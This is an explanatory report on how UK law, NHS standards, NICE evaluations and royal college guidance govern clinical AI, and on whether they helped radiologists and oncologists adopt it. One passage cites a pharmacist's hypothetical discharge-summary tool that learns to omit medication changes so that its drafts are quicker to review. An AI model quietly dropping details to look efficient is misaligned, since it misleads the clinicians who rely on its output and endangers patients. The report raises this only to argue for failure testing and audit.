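# National guidance and safety standards for clinical AI in the United Kingdom: have they helped specialists to adopt it?

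## Who decides whether an NHS specialist may use an AI tool

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that helps to diagnose individual patients, plan their treatment or document their care. Hospital specialists in the United Kingdom's National Health Service (NHS) use it to outline organs and tumours on radiotherapy scans, to look for nodules in lung cancer screening and, increasingly, to draft consultation notes. A tool reaches the clinic through separate decisions by its manufacturer, certifying bodies, national agencies and the hospital that buys it, and only some of those decisions have the force of law. No single authority licenses doctors to use these tools. The laws, standards, evaluations and professional guidance together make up the UK's framework for clinical AI.

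A common view is that national guidance and standards helped to bring AI into specialists' routine use, meaning ordinary care outside a trial or pilot. This view involves three claims. The first is that UK specialists use AI routinely, and the second is that the guidance and standards contributed to this. The third concerns whether other European countries have equivalents, and it matters mainly as a test of the second. If hospitals in a country with no such framework took up AI just as fast, the British framework would deserve less credit. Whether the use is safe is a separate question, since a department can run a tool every day without having done the safety work that the rules require.

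The Royal College of Radiologists is the professional body for radiologists and for clinical oncologists, the doctors who plan and give radiotherapy. Its *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 69% of radiology departments and 63% of cancer services were using AI tools at the college's 2024 census. These percentages do not show how many doctors use the tools or how many patients' scans are processed by them. The college argues that effective regulation can strengthen clinicians' confidence and support adoption, and it offers members training and guidance. But it also reports that many members distrust the tools' accuracy, worry about liability and think AI is poorly regulated. Its argument is about what better regulation would achieve, so it is little evidence that existing regulation led to the current use of AI.

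Stephen Harden, the college's president, placed radiologists and clinical oncologists "at the forefront of healthcare AI" but complained of gaps in the regulatory framework in the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (September 2026). The University of Cambridge's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) goes further, arguing that much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI. Both could be right if the institutions are good enough in some places and missing in others. Following one product from its manufacturer to the clinic helps to show where they are good enough and where they are missing.

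### Device law and the risk classes

The manufacturer of a program that reads chest X-rays and marks those that may show lung cancer first has to establish whether the program is a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, explains the test in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, monitoring or treatment of disease, whatever technology it uses. Regulators find the intended purpose in the labelling, instructions for use and advertising, so a program sold to find cancer qualifies.

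The manufacturer then has to place the device in a risk class, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). An outside organisation must certify any device in Class IIa or above. An approved body does this for the British UKCA mark, and a notified body does it for the European CE mark. For a Class I device, the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and registers it with the MHRA, without any outside examination.

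The MHRA says that approved bodies carry out the assessments for the UKCA mark. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals*, draft guidance for hospitals that want to buy imaging AI, mistakenly attributes the mark to an assessment by the MHRA.

Two rules classify most software. Rule 10 puts a diagnostic device in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA considers software to do this if it provides the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for making one, or if the manufacturer claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. The chest X-ray program meets at least the last condition, so its manufacturer would need an outside certificate. Software counts as an active device, so Rule 12 puts it in Class I by default if no other rule applies.

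Because Class I is the default, manufacturers can place a great deal of software there on their own word. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a national commission that the MHRA set up to advise on AI regulation concluded that manufacturers have self-declared many AI devices as Class I. It also concluded that the risks and benefits of these products to patients are poorly understood as a result, and that some may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. For a hospital, this means that an independent body may have examined the evidence for a product "registered with the MHRA", or the registration may rest only on the manufacturer's own declaration.

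In May 2026 the MHRA (2026) published draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations for comment. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the updated classification rules may move some products into a different class and place more requirements on their manufacturers. Another firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, gives the expected dates as December 2026 for adoption and June 2027 for entry into force, if Parliament agrees.

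Most devices will still reach the UK by the European route. More than 90% of the medical devices registered for use in the UK carry a CE mark, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). In October 2026 the government decided to keep accepting such devices indefinitely, though EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the plan still needs legislation. The 90% figure covers medical devices of every kind, and the share among AI products could differ. But if British and continental hospitals largely buy products with the same European mark, device approval cannot explain much of any difference in how far they use them, and a specifically British effect would have to come from the steps after device approval.

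### From the market to the clinic

A certificate allows the manufacturer to sell the chest X-ray program. To sell it to the NHS in England, the company also needs a clinical safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The standard DCB0129 governs this work. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, says in the developers' version of *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* that DCB0129 is legally required, and warns that NHS organisations will not be able to use a technology that fails to meet it. If the software is also a medical device, the manufacturer must also follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard, so the company in this example does two overlapping sets of risk paperwork.

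The next step is the purchase. The NHS has a checklist for buying digital products, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and ease of use. NHS England calls it the national baseline for digital technologies entering the NHS and social care. Yet in its DTAC guide for adopters, NHS England says only that hospitals "may wish to use" the checklist when they buy. A supplier would be unwise to approach a hospital without a completed DTAC form, but that wording lets the hospital decide how much weight to give it.

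None of this shows that the program helps patients. The college says in its deployment guidance that regulatory approval does not necessarily mean a tool will be clinically effective, or worth its cost, in the hospital that plans to use it. Assessing effectiveness and value is the job of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS. NICE also publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which groups products by what they do and sets out the evidence each group should have. The requirements are more demanding for a product that diagnoses than for one that books appointments. Meeting them does not license a product, but companies use the framework to plan their studies and buyers use it to judge them.

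NICE has reviewed chest X-ray AI through an early value assessment, a process that can allow a promising technology to be used for a limited time while more evidence is gathered. It found too little evidence and recommended that hospitals have access to the software only through research or funding from outside core NHS budgets, and that centres already using it do so within a proper evaluation. The products remained legal to sell and use. *Latest news*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's official list of regulatory developments, records that in May 2025 an AI system for suspected skin cancer received a conditional recommendation for three years of NHS use.

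The decision therefore falls to the hospital, and the Royal College of Radiologists describes how to make it. Clinical and imaging leads should agree what problem they want to solve and at what point in the patient's care they will use the tool. It might sort the queue so that suspicious images are read first, support the reader's decision, or search old images for missed cancers. The leads should check that the manufacturer's regulated intended purpose matches that use. Before switching the tool on, they should record how the service performs without AI: the number of chest X-rays a year, the time from referral to report, and the number of cancers found and missed.

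They can also run the program in "shadow mode" on past films whose outcome is known, to measure its sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) and specificity (the share of patients without cancer it correctly clears). Running it on films where human readers missed a cancer gives some idea of what it would add. The college advises going ahead only if the tests confirm the claimed accuracy and the clinical effect is large enough to justify the product.

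The college concedes that formal evaluation depends on the resources of each imaging network, and that AI projects usually rely on industry, innovation or research funding because there is at first too little evidence for a normal business case. In England, the hospital must also make its own clinical safety case under the DCB0160 standard and check that the manufacturer has met a separate standard, DCB0129.

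The specialist is the last to decide. The royal colleges can only advise their members, but the General Medical Council (GMC) has power over doctors because no one can practise medicine in the UK without its registration. In March 2025, Smith and Ives noted in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* that the codes of conduct of the GMC and of the nursing and allied health regulators did not mention AI. Yet in earlier research they cited, clinicians had looked to their regulators for reassurance that using AI would not endanger their registration. Smith and Ives welcomed the guidance that the radiographers' professional body had already written, but worried that separate guidance for each profession would create a patchwork, since several professions often care for the same patient. A doctor's general duties of competence and care cover AI even if the code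 doesn't mention it, but in 2025 doctors lacked help in applying them. The census figures show that many departments had adopted AI by then anyway.

### What binds whom

These instruments differ in what happens if somebody ignores them. A law such as the device regulations binds the manufacturer, and selling an unlawful device is an offence. A mandatory standard comes from an NHS body but carries a legal duty, which here falls partly on the company and partly on the hospital. An evaluation by NICE is a judgement about value. A hospital that uses a tool despite a cautious evaluation may struggle to fund it or defend the decision, but it has not used an illegal product. Advice from a royal college relies on persuasion, though a court or a regulator may later treat it as evidence of good practice.

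| Instrument | Kind | Who acts | Whom it binds | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Law | Manufacturer; approved or notified body from Class IIa up; MHRA registers and enforces | Manufacturers | Great Britain |
| DCB0129 | Mandatory standard | Manufacturer | Manufacturers of health software | England |
| DCB0160 | Mandatory standard | Hospital | Hospitals and other deployers | England |
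| DTAC | Purchasing checklist | Buyer | Suppliers, where a buyer insists on it | England |
| NICE early value assessment | Evaluation | NICE | Nobody directly; it steers spending | England |
| Royal college guidance | Advice | College | Nobody | UK |
| GMC code of conduct | Professional standard | GMC | Doctors | UK |

The hospital therefore makes the final decision on whether a specialist has an AI tool. The MHRA can keep a product off the market and NICE can make it hard to fund, but neither can provide it to a radiologist. This matters when judging whether national rules have helped adoption, because they affect use mostly through several hundred local decisions, which also depend on staffing, money and what the scanner supplier offers.

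### Ambient voice technology and the edge of device law

The chest X-ray program was an easy case because its purpose is obviously medical. Ambient voice technology (AI scribe software) is a harder case. It transcribes a consultation and drafts the notes or letters. Summarising a consultation is clerical work, but the next doctor to see the patient may act on the summary.

For a time, the NHS responded to this doubt about AI scribes by asking suppliers to register them, and NHS England invited suppliers to join a national registry in October 2025. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, registered products must have Class I medical device status and a current DTAC assessment. In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists took the view that scribes needed MHRA approval if they used generative AI to summarise rather than only transcribe.

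The MHRA decided otherwise on 29 July 2026. Its guidance gives nine examples. Five are scribes that do not count as medical devices: one produces a transcript, one produces a summary, one arranges the information into structured fields such as a medication list, one suggests clinical codes for conditions the speakers named aloud, and one drafts a discharge summary or letter. In each case a clinician reviews the output, and the scribe adds no clinical suggestions of its own.

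The other four are devices. One offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments. Another drafts a report from dictation and test results and then recommends diagnoses. A third saves its notes to the record without review and orders follow-up tests by itself. The fourth does the same thing as the ordinary summariser and is a device only because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A manufacturer cannot avoid device status by printing "not for diagnosis" on the label if its sales material suggests the opposite. An update can also change a product's status, so the MHRA expects manufacturers to reassess the product every time they alter it.

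The technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarity in its statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), but many doctors were unhappy. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that a scribe does more than take dictation, because it determines what is important enough to go into the summary, and that such choices can sway a clinical decision. The college also objects that similar products may face different rules depending on how companies market them. The MHRA's own example of two identical summarisers shows that this can happen.

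The MHRA relies on the clinician to read and correct the draft. How well this works depends on whether the clinician can spot the errors. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports a worry about "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it classes as inessential before transcribing the rest. A doctor checking the summary would notice the gap only by remembering what was said.

The change probably weakened checks before use less than the reaction suggests, because the old requirement was for Class I, where manufacturers assess their own products. The larger loss is after sale, because manufacturers' legal duty to monitor medical devices once they are on sale does not cover scribes outside device law. The Royal College of Physicians expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors as a result.

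*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter NHS England sent to hospitals on the same day, supports this. Under the letter, which the MHRA's chief executive also signed, users remain responsible for reviewing and approving whatever the software generates before anyone relies on it for care. Boards must assure themselves that staff are trained, that contracts allow them to audit the product, and that somebody checks whether a new feature has turned it into a medical device. That last check takes some work, because the letter also tells hospitals to buy scribes that can connect to the electronic patient record. NHS England expects these scribes eventually to order medicines and tests, which is where the MHRA draws the line between software that is a medical device and software that is not.

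### England and the other three nations

Much of what people call the UK framework is English. DCB0129, DCB0160 and DTAC belong to the NHS in England. The Royal College of Radiologists refers to equivalents of DTAC in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but does not name them. NICE writes primarily for England, and ministers in the other nations decide how far to follow its guidance. The Scottish Health Technologies Group and Health Technology Wales evaluate devices and other non-drug technologies for their own nations, while Northern Ireland generally relies on NICE. The GMC and the medical royal colleges work across all four nations, so radiologists in Glasgow and Leeds answer to the same professional regulator even though their hospitals follow different purchasing rules.

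Device law also differs within the UK. The 2002 regulations cover England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland follows the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. The two sets of rules classify devices differently. The government has promised to close some of these gaps. In October 2026 it accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, and the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) commits the government to a coordinated approach across the UK.

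For now, the rules for a product like the plain summarising scribe differ across the UK. It is not a medical device in England or Scotland. In England, the national safety standards still apply to it as health software. Those standards do not apply in Scotland, so it needs a formal safety case only if the Scottish health service or the local health board asks for one. In Northern Ireland, the MHRA's July guidance does not settle whether it is a medical device, because EU law governs that question.

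## Three explanations of why specialists adopted AI

Hospitals make the final decision on AI tools, so national guidance and standards could only have increased specialists' use of AI by changing what hospitals and doctors were willing to do. Some people think the guidance and standards did this by making AI safer and easier to choose. Others think the rules suit AI badly and slow hospitals down, so specialists adopted it in spite of them. A third possibility is that hospitals adopted AI because they were short of staff, found money for it or bought scanners that came with it, and would have done much the same under different rules.

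All three explanations could be partly true, and the Royal College of Radiologists has published evidence for each. But they differ on whether specialists would use less AI today if the British guidance and standards had never existed.

### Guidance and standards make adoption easier

A hospital that has never bought an AI tool has to judge an unfamiliar product, often with no expert of its own. In April 2023 the college brought together radiologists, NHS managers and AI companies to discuss what was holding back AI in imaging. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Overcoming Barriers to AI Implementation in Imaging* (2023), delegates agreed that hospital leaders could be averse to risk. They put this down to a lack of expert knowledge and to the lack of national or regional guidelines for choosing, introducing and assessing AI tools. The argument that guidance helps adoption builds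 on that diagnosis:

1. Few hospitals can evaluate AI well on their own. A national evaluation, or one set of approved documents, spares each of them from starting afresh.
2. Doctors hesitate to use AI if they think they will carry the blame for its errors. Guidance from a national or professional body gives them cover, because doctors who followed it can show that they acted responsibly.
3. Staff stop using tools that work badly. Device certification, safety standards and national evaluations filter out weak products, so staff have better experiences with the rest.
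4. Doctors and patients accept AI more readily when they trust the institutions that oversee it.
5. Guidance and standards therefore led UK specialists to adopt AI sooner, or more widely, than they otherwise would have.

Several prominent people hold some version of this explanation. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, argues that the NHS will realise AI's opportunities only with a modern regulatory framework that "accelerates safe adoption". Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, expects better monitoring of AI devices to "give doctors confidence to use AI tools". Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who chaired the national commission's technology working group, wants monitoring throughout a product's working life, partly so that clinicians can judge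 when to question its output. In its reflections on the commission, the University of Cambridge argues that people gain confidence in medical AI not from publicity campaigns but from meeting systems that improve their care, with safeguards they understand and a way to seek redress if something goes wrong.

These are nearly all claims about what better regulation would do. Harden complains of gaps in the existing framework, so can hardly be crediting it with radiologists' use of AI.

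The experience of general practitioners (GPs, the NHS's family doctors) suggests that a lack of guidance may discourage adoption. The Nuffield Trust's 2025 report *How are GPs using AI?*, written with the GPs' royal college, draws on a survey of 2,108 GPs and on focus groups. AI scribes had national guidance, but for other tools GPs depended on policies made by their own practice or by their integrated care board, which plans local NHS services. Some boards reportedly banned all AI, while others encouraged GPs to try it. GPs asked for clear national standards. A lack of regulatory oversight concerned 88% of GPs who did not use AI, 78% of those using tools their practice had chosen and 74% of those using tools they had found themselves.

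This fits the idea that missing guidance discourages doctors from using AI, but the gap is modest, and about three-quarters of the users were worried too. The survey also can't show whether worry deters use or use reduces worry. The second is quite plausible, since earlier research described in the GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* found that doctors who used AI were more likely to view it favourably.

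The nearest thing to a study of specialists is *Black box no more* (Stogiannos, Litosseliti and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 245 survey responses from imaging and radiotherapy staff in late 2022. Respondents regarded governance frameworks as central to adopting AI, along with training, leadership and teamwork. But the survey collected opinions about what mattered and did not compare AI use in hospitals with and without such frameworks.

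Other results from the survey by Stogiannos and colleagues suggest that national guidance may not have been saving hospitals much work at the time. About 36% of respondents said their organisation used a locally developed framework to check whether AI worked well there. Only 2.5% reported using an established one, such as the Royal College of Radiologists' framework for detecting lung nodules. On a separate question, 42% said they were unsure whether their organisation used any AI governance framework. The survey had sought out people who already knew something about AI, so the respondents' co-workers were probably even less aware of such frameworks.

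The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare gathered views much more widely, through workshops, polling and round tables, and found broad agreement that good regulation can build confidence and help adoption. This too is evidence of what people believe. At round tables with professional bodies, participants also feared that staff would rely too heavily on AI, especially if a system seemed to have official endorsement. If they are right, the trust created by national approval could increase the use of AI but make that use less safe.

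Auto-contouring software outlines organs or tumours on radiotherapy scans for a professional to check. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* attributes the software's benefits to the maturity of the technology and to staff's familiarity with its strengths and limitations. Guidance may have helped staff to learn those limitations, but the college doesn't make that argument.

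The bodies that credit guidance with encouraging adoption have inferred the link from doctors' opinions and from the obstacles hospitals describe, but none has tested it. If guidance does encourage adoption, use of a tool should rise after guidance on it appears, and rise faster than use of similar tools without guidance. Hospitals should also be doing the safety work that the standards require, because standards won't reassure anyone if they aren't followed. Doctors who know the guidance should be more confident than those who don't, and countries without comparable guidance or standards should adopt the same products more slowly.

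### The rules lag behind AI or get in its way

Yvette Khozam, a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at West London NHS Trust, thinks that England's safety standards belong to an earlier kind of software. In Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, she compares traditional software to a recipe, in which the same steps give the same result. Her criticism of DCB0129 and DCB0160, the standards for manufacturers and hospitals, forms the core of a broader case that the rules obstruct AI:

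1. The standards suit software with fixed logic. They assume that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all its risks, and that it will work in the clinic as it did in the test.
2. AI can break all of these assumptions. It may respond differently to identical cases, and an upgrade in the background can change its behaviour without anybody in the hospital noticing.
3. National bodies revise the rules slowly. The standards rest on a framework from 2013 and had their last substantial update in 2018, and a review began only in December 2024.
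4. In the meantime, each hospital runs its own approvals with its own forms, and companies and clinical teams repeat similar paperwork at every site.
5. Device approval examines a product at one point in time, which makes it harder to improve a product that is already in use.
6. Specialists therefore use less AI than they otherwise would, or use it without the assurance that the rules should provide.

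Khozam describes the result as a catch-22 in which hospitals either use AI to improve care "or wait years for governance". She writes that many rely on local arrangements while the national review continues. HTN reports that the commission similarly thinks the current legal framework for devices may hinder the use of innovations that could benefit patients, and that the MHRA should provide a clear way to manage and authorise changes to a product in advance. To address the same problem, the commission also proposes staged authorisation, in which hospitals would first use a new device under close supervision.

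In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, a radiologist who uses AI to help report prostate MRI scans says that it "probably helps" but that implementing it was a long and "convoluted" process. The radiologist doesn't say what caused the delay, which may have been regulation, the hospital's computer systems or its purchasing department.

Critics make two complaints about the rules, which call for opposite remedies. One is that the rules require too much work, and the other is that they require the wrong work and miss the risks particular to AI. Khozam mainly makes the second. Her example is a tool that drafts discharge summaries, learns that leaving out details makes them quicker to review, and begins to omit changes in medication. She wants suppliers to run tests designed to make their products fail, and hospitals to log and review what the tools write. Her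 proposals would probably give hospitals more to do before and after they switch a tool on. Her argument is stronger for software that writes text than for a contouring program that does not change between updates and behaves much more like the software the standards were written for.

The division is visible in the responses to the commission's call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), respondents rated the current framework's effect on innovation as follows:

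| Respondents | Too loose or somewhat loose | Too restrictive or somewhat restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 77% | not reported |
| Healthcare professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Healthcare providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | not reported | 65% |

The organisations that have to complete the paperwork were more likely than the professionals who work in them to find the rules restrictive. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are a poor guide to what all clinicians or hospitals think. Still, more of the professionals wanted tighter control than looser, which doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that doctors want to use AI and regulators obstruct them.

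In 2023, AI companies mostly blamed barriers other than regulation, although they have the clearest interest in blaming it. The Royal College of Radiologists surveyed 15 companies before its stakeholder day and let them choose any number of barriers. Of these companies, 87% chose limited NHS funding, 80% chose limited access to technical expertise, and only 33% chose regulatory and legal barriers. When the companies described barriers in their own words, however, information governance (the rules and paperwork for handling patients' data) made up 21% of the answers, the same share as funding. The difficulty seems to have come more from hospitals' separate procedures than from the law on medical devices.

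The most popular solution among delegates at the stakeholder day was a single national set of information governance policies. This complicates the argument that national guidance obstructs adoption. Repeated local paperwork is an obstacle because national rules leave so much to each hospital. Someone who believes guidance helps could use the same evidence to argue for more of it.

Obstruction by the rules could explain why specialists use AI less than they otherwise would, but not why any of them adopted it. If the rules do hold hospitals back, there should be long delays between deciding to buy a tool and first using it on patients. Lightly regulated tools, such as general chatbots, should also spread faster than certified imaging products of similar value to doctors. Hospitals should often fail to complete the safety work because it is too burdensome or doesn't suit the product, and countries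 with simpler procedures should be ahead in adopting AI.

### Staff shortages, money and convenience

Radiology departments have had strong reasons to look for help regardless of the rules. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that the UK was short of 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists in 2025, or 32% of the number needed for safe and effective care. It put the shortfall at 29% in 2024, though refinements to its method make comparisons between years difficult. It expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if no action is taken. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by an average of 5.9% a year and the workforce that interprets them by 3.9%.

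Hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on getting the remaining scans reported. They paid about £241 million to outside companies and spent the rest on overtime for their own staff and on temporary doctors. These companies reported roughly 28% of CT scans and 24% of MRI scans. The college notes that £362 million would have paid the salaries of 3,033 consultants, which is more than the shortfall. The college uses the census to campaign for more radiologists, and its shortfall figure is a judgement about need rather than a count of vacant posts. But hospitals did spend the money, which gives them an obvious reason to try software designed to speed up reporting.

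The case that such forces explain adoption goes like this:

1. Departments have more scans than their radiologists can report in working hours, so anything that might save time is attractive.
2. Hospitals adopt AI when somebody pays for it. They must usually find the money for software in their day-to-day budgets, which are tighter than their budgets for equipment, so earmarked funding makes a large difference.
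3. Some AI comes with equipment that a hospital would have bought anyway.
4. Doctors can open a chatbot on their own phone or computer without asking the hospital.
5. Specialists would therefore have adopted about as much AI under quite different guidance and standards.

There is some direct evidence on equipment. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 41% of departments used AI to acquire images, and thought this might be an underestimate because AI inside a scanner "may go unnoticed". A department that hasn't noticed the AI probably didn't consult guidance on adopting it. In the 2022 survey by Stogiannos and colleagues, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to buy a product if the AI were embedded in imaging or radiotherapy equipment or software, while 23% said they would not.

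The evidence on chatbots comes mostly from outside radiology. The Nuffield Trust found that 11% of GPs used only AI tools they had obtained themselves, and another 4% combined these with tools from their practice. Doctors under 35 were the most likely to have obtained their own. National standards for hospitals can't have had much effect on this. But the finding does little to explain adoption in radiotherapy, where nobody can plan treatment with a tool they obtained themselves.

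One weakness of the staff-shortage explanation is that AI doesn't seem to have saved radiologists much work. Among departments using it to interpret images, 13% of clinical directors reported a lighter workload, 15% a heavier one, and most of the rest no change. One radiologist complained in the census that AI slowed down the reporting of stroke scans, because it was often wrong and radiologists then had to note the disagreement in the report. Hospitals could still have bought the tools in the hope of saving time, and some may keep them because they catch more disease. The shortage would then better explain why departments tried AI than why they kept it. The explanation fits radiotherapy better, since 76% of the cancer centres that use AI for contouring told the college that it reduced their workload.

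A shortage can also prevent adoption. Introducing a tool takes time from radiologists and IT staff, and the companies surveyed in 2023 often found that clinicians were enthusiastic but too busy to take on new projects. If need were all that mattered, the departments with the fewest radiologists for their workload would use the most AI. Comparing departments should be possible because the shortfall ranges from 16% in South East Scotland to 50% in the north of Scotland, and within England from 22% in London to 43% in the North East. The comparison would need to account for hospitals' size and funding, because specialist and teaching hospitals are generally better funded and have smaller shortfalls.

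The effect of money is harder to separate from that of guidance. When a national programme both pays for a tool and tells hospitals how to use it, either could explain why they adopt it. If money matters more, hospitals should adopt funded tools even when the official evaluation is lukewarm, and rarely adopt recommended tools that nobody pays for. Use should also rise when hospitals replace their scanners, whatever guidance was published that year, and doctors should use convenient chatbots at similar rates in countries with very different rules.

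### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The fact that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI by 2025 doesn't show whether national guidance helped. Guidance may have encouraged adoption, rules may have slowed an even faster rise, or the rules may have made no difference. Comparisons between groups of doctors are more informative. In June 2025, 63% of the 571 doctors who answered the question for the Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians* said that they rarely or never used AI in clinical practice. They worked under the same device law and professional regulator as radiologists, so the shared parts of the national framework are evidently not enough to produce frequent use. The 63% and 75% figures aren't directly comparable, because a department counts as a user if it has a single tool. An argument that guidance helped would need to rest on the more specific advice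 that radiologists have, or on comparisons of similar tools within radiology.

DCB0129, DCB0160 and the DTAC purchasing checklist apply only in England, so the UK's four nations can also be compared. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, all cancer centres in Wales used AI in 2025, compared with 83% in England, 60% in Scotland and 50% in Northern Ireland. In radiology, every hospital in Northern Ireland used AI for at least one purpose. Hospitals can therefore adopt AI without being bound by England's standards. But the numbers of cancer centres are small, and Scotland's 60% is three of five. Companies also prepare their products for the much larger English market, so Welsh hospitals may benefit from safety work that English rules required.

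Compliance data could do more to weaken than to confirm the claim that guidance helped specialists adopt AI. If most hospitals used AI without completing the safety case that DCB0160 requires, their confidence could not have come from completing it, although a royal college's advice or a NICE evaluation might still have reassured them. Poor compliance alone would not show whether the rules obstructed adoption or were irrelevant to it. That would depend on what hospitals did when the paperwork was missing. If they postponed using the tool, the rules slowed them down. If they went ahead, the rules had little effect on adoption, though perhaps a large one on safety.

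Guidance also can't have caused use that came before it. Healthcare in Europe's *AI in the GP office* describes a survey in which a fifth of UK GPs had taken up AI tools despite having no formal guidance or clear work policies. Similarly, Khozam recounts that the NHS's national chief clinical information officer had to order hospitals to stop using AI scribes that didn't meet the standards. In these cases the guidance was a response to what doctors were already doing, and could at most have influenced how use spread afterwards.

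In imaging, it is less clear whether guidance came before adoption. In 2023 the Royal College of Radiologists described only limited clinical use of AI across the NHS and was still developing its guidance on validating AI for lung imaging. Since then, AI use has become much more common and more guidance has been published, but the shortage of radiologists has also worsened. In June 2026, when most departments already had AI, the college was still asking the NHS for practical guidance on choosing, introducing and monitoring it, as Digital Health News' *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* (2026) reports. This suggests hospitals didn't wait for complete guidance, though they may have found the partial guidance useful.

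If guidance works by making doctors feel protected, it should make them more confident about using AI. There is little sign of this so far. The 2023–24 survey behind the GMC's research found that doctors were uncertain about the risks of AI and their professional responsibilities when using it. In a more recent survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 78% of members supported the use of AI in their specialty, despite their worries about accuracy and liability. Doctors seem willing to use AI before they feel protected. Surveying the same doctors before and after new guidance would provide better evidence, because a single survey can't show whether guidance failed or whether doctors would have been even less confident without it.

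The comparison requires evidence from outside Britain. EY (2026) and the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland found that 58% of physicians in Ireland used AI, mainly generative tools, despite clear gaps in training and governance. This suggests that doctors don't need British-style guidance before they will use a chatbot. The finding is less relevant to radiology and radiotherapy, where hospitals have to buy the products and fit them into their systems. For those specialties, the useful comparison is with countries that have no equivalent of NICE's evaluations or England's safety standards but whose hospitals buy the same CE-marked products. That comparison would have to allow for differences in funding and staffing.

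## How much specialists use AI in the UK and elsewhere in Europe

The most reliable figures on British specialists' use of AI cover radiology and clinical oncology, because the Royal College of Radiologists takes a yearly census of both. For other hospital specialties, and for most of Europe, the evidence comes from surveys that doctors chose to answer. Much of the use reported in those surveys involves ChatGPT and other general chatbots, which doctors often use without involving their hospital. Anyone claiming that Britain leads therefore needs to specify whether they mean this kind of use or the use of AI adopted by hospitals.

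### Radiology departments and cancer centres

According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024, as did 81% of cancer centres, up from 63%. The college surveys the clinical director of every radiology department and the head of service at every cancer centre in the UK. All of them responded in 2025, so the results couldn't be skewed by enthusiasts being more likely to reply. The figures don't separate pilots from use in ordinary care.

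The rise of six percentage points in radiology amounts to only around ten departments, if each trust or health board (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) has one. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*, 27 trusts and health boards made up 17% of the total, which implies about 160 altogether.

The Royal College of Radiologists also broke the 2025 radiology figure down by what the AI was for, and asked the departments using each type how it had affected their workload:

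| Use of AI | Departments using it | Effect on workload in those departments |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to interpret images | 58% | 13% reported less work, 15% more |
| Acquiring images | 41% | More reported an increase than a decrease |
| Putting images in order of urgency | 26% | 23% reported less work |
| Staff rotas | 13% | More reported an increase than a decrease |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% reported less work |
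| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% reported less work |

Software that schedules rotas and appointments isn't clinical AI, since it plays no part in diagnosis or treatment. The share of departments using clinical AI is therefore between 58%, the figure for interpreting images, and 75%, the overall figure.

The college argues from these results that the government should invest more in administrative tools, and says that report drafting has the best effect on workload. But 11% of 160 departments is about 18, and 24% of 18 is about four. The opinions of about four clinical directors are weak evidence for a national investment, though the college has other reasons for wanting to cut radiologists' paperwork.

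It is hard to tell whether AI is becoming less of a burden, because the college reported its 2024 and 2025 results differently. In 2024 it gave a single result for all AI tools together: 6% of the departments using them had less work, 37% had more and 56% noticed no significant change. In 2025 it gave separate results for each tool. The college suggests that AI which speeds up scanning creates more scans to report, and that AI which marks features on a scan gives the radiologist more to consider. The extra work could therefore help departments find more disease early, but the census did not measure how much disease they found.

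Cancer centres use AI more narrowly and like it better. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 81% used it to outline tumours or organs for radiotherapy, the same share that used AI for any purpose. Almost every centre with AI therefore uses it for outlining, and many use it for little else. Only 35% used AI to check treatment plans, and 26% used it to draft reports. 29% of the centres that drafted reports with AI said it reduced their workload.

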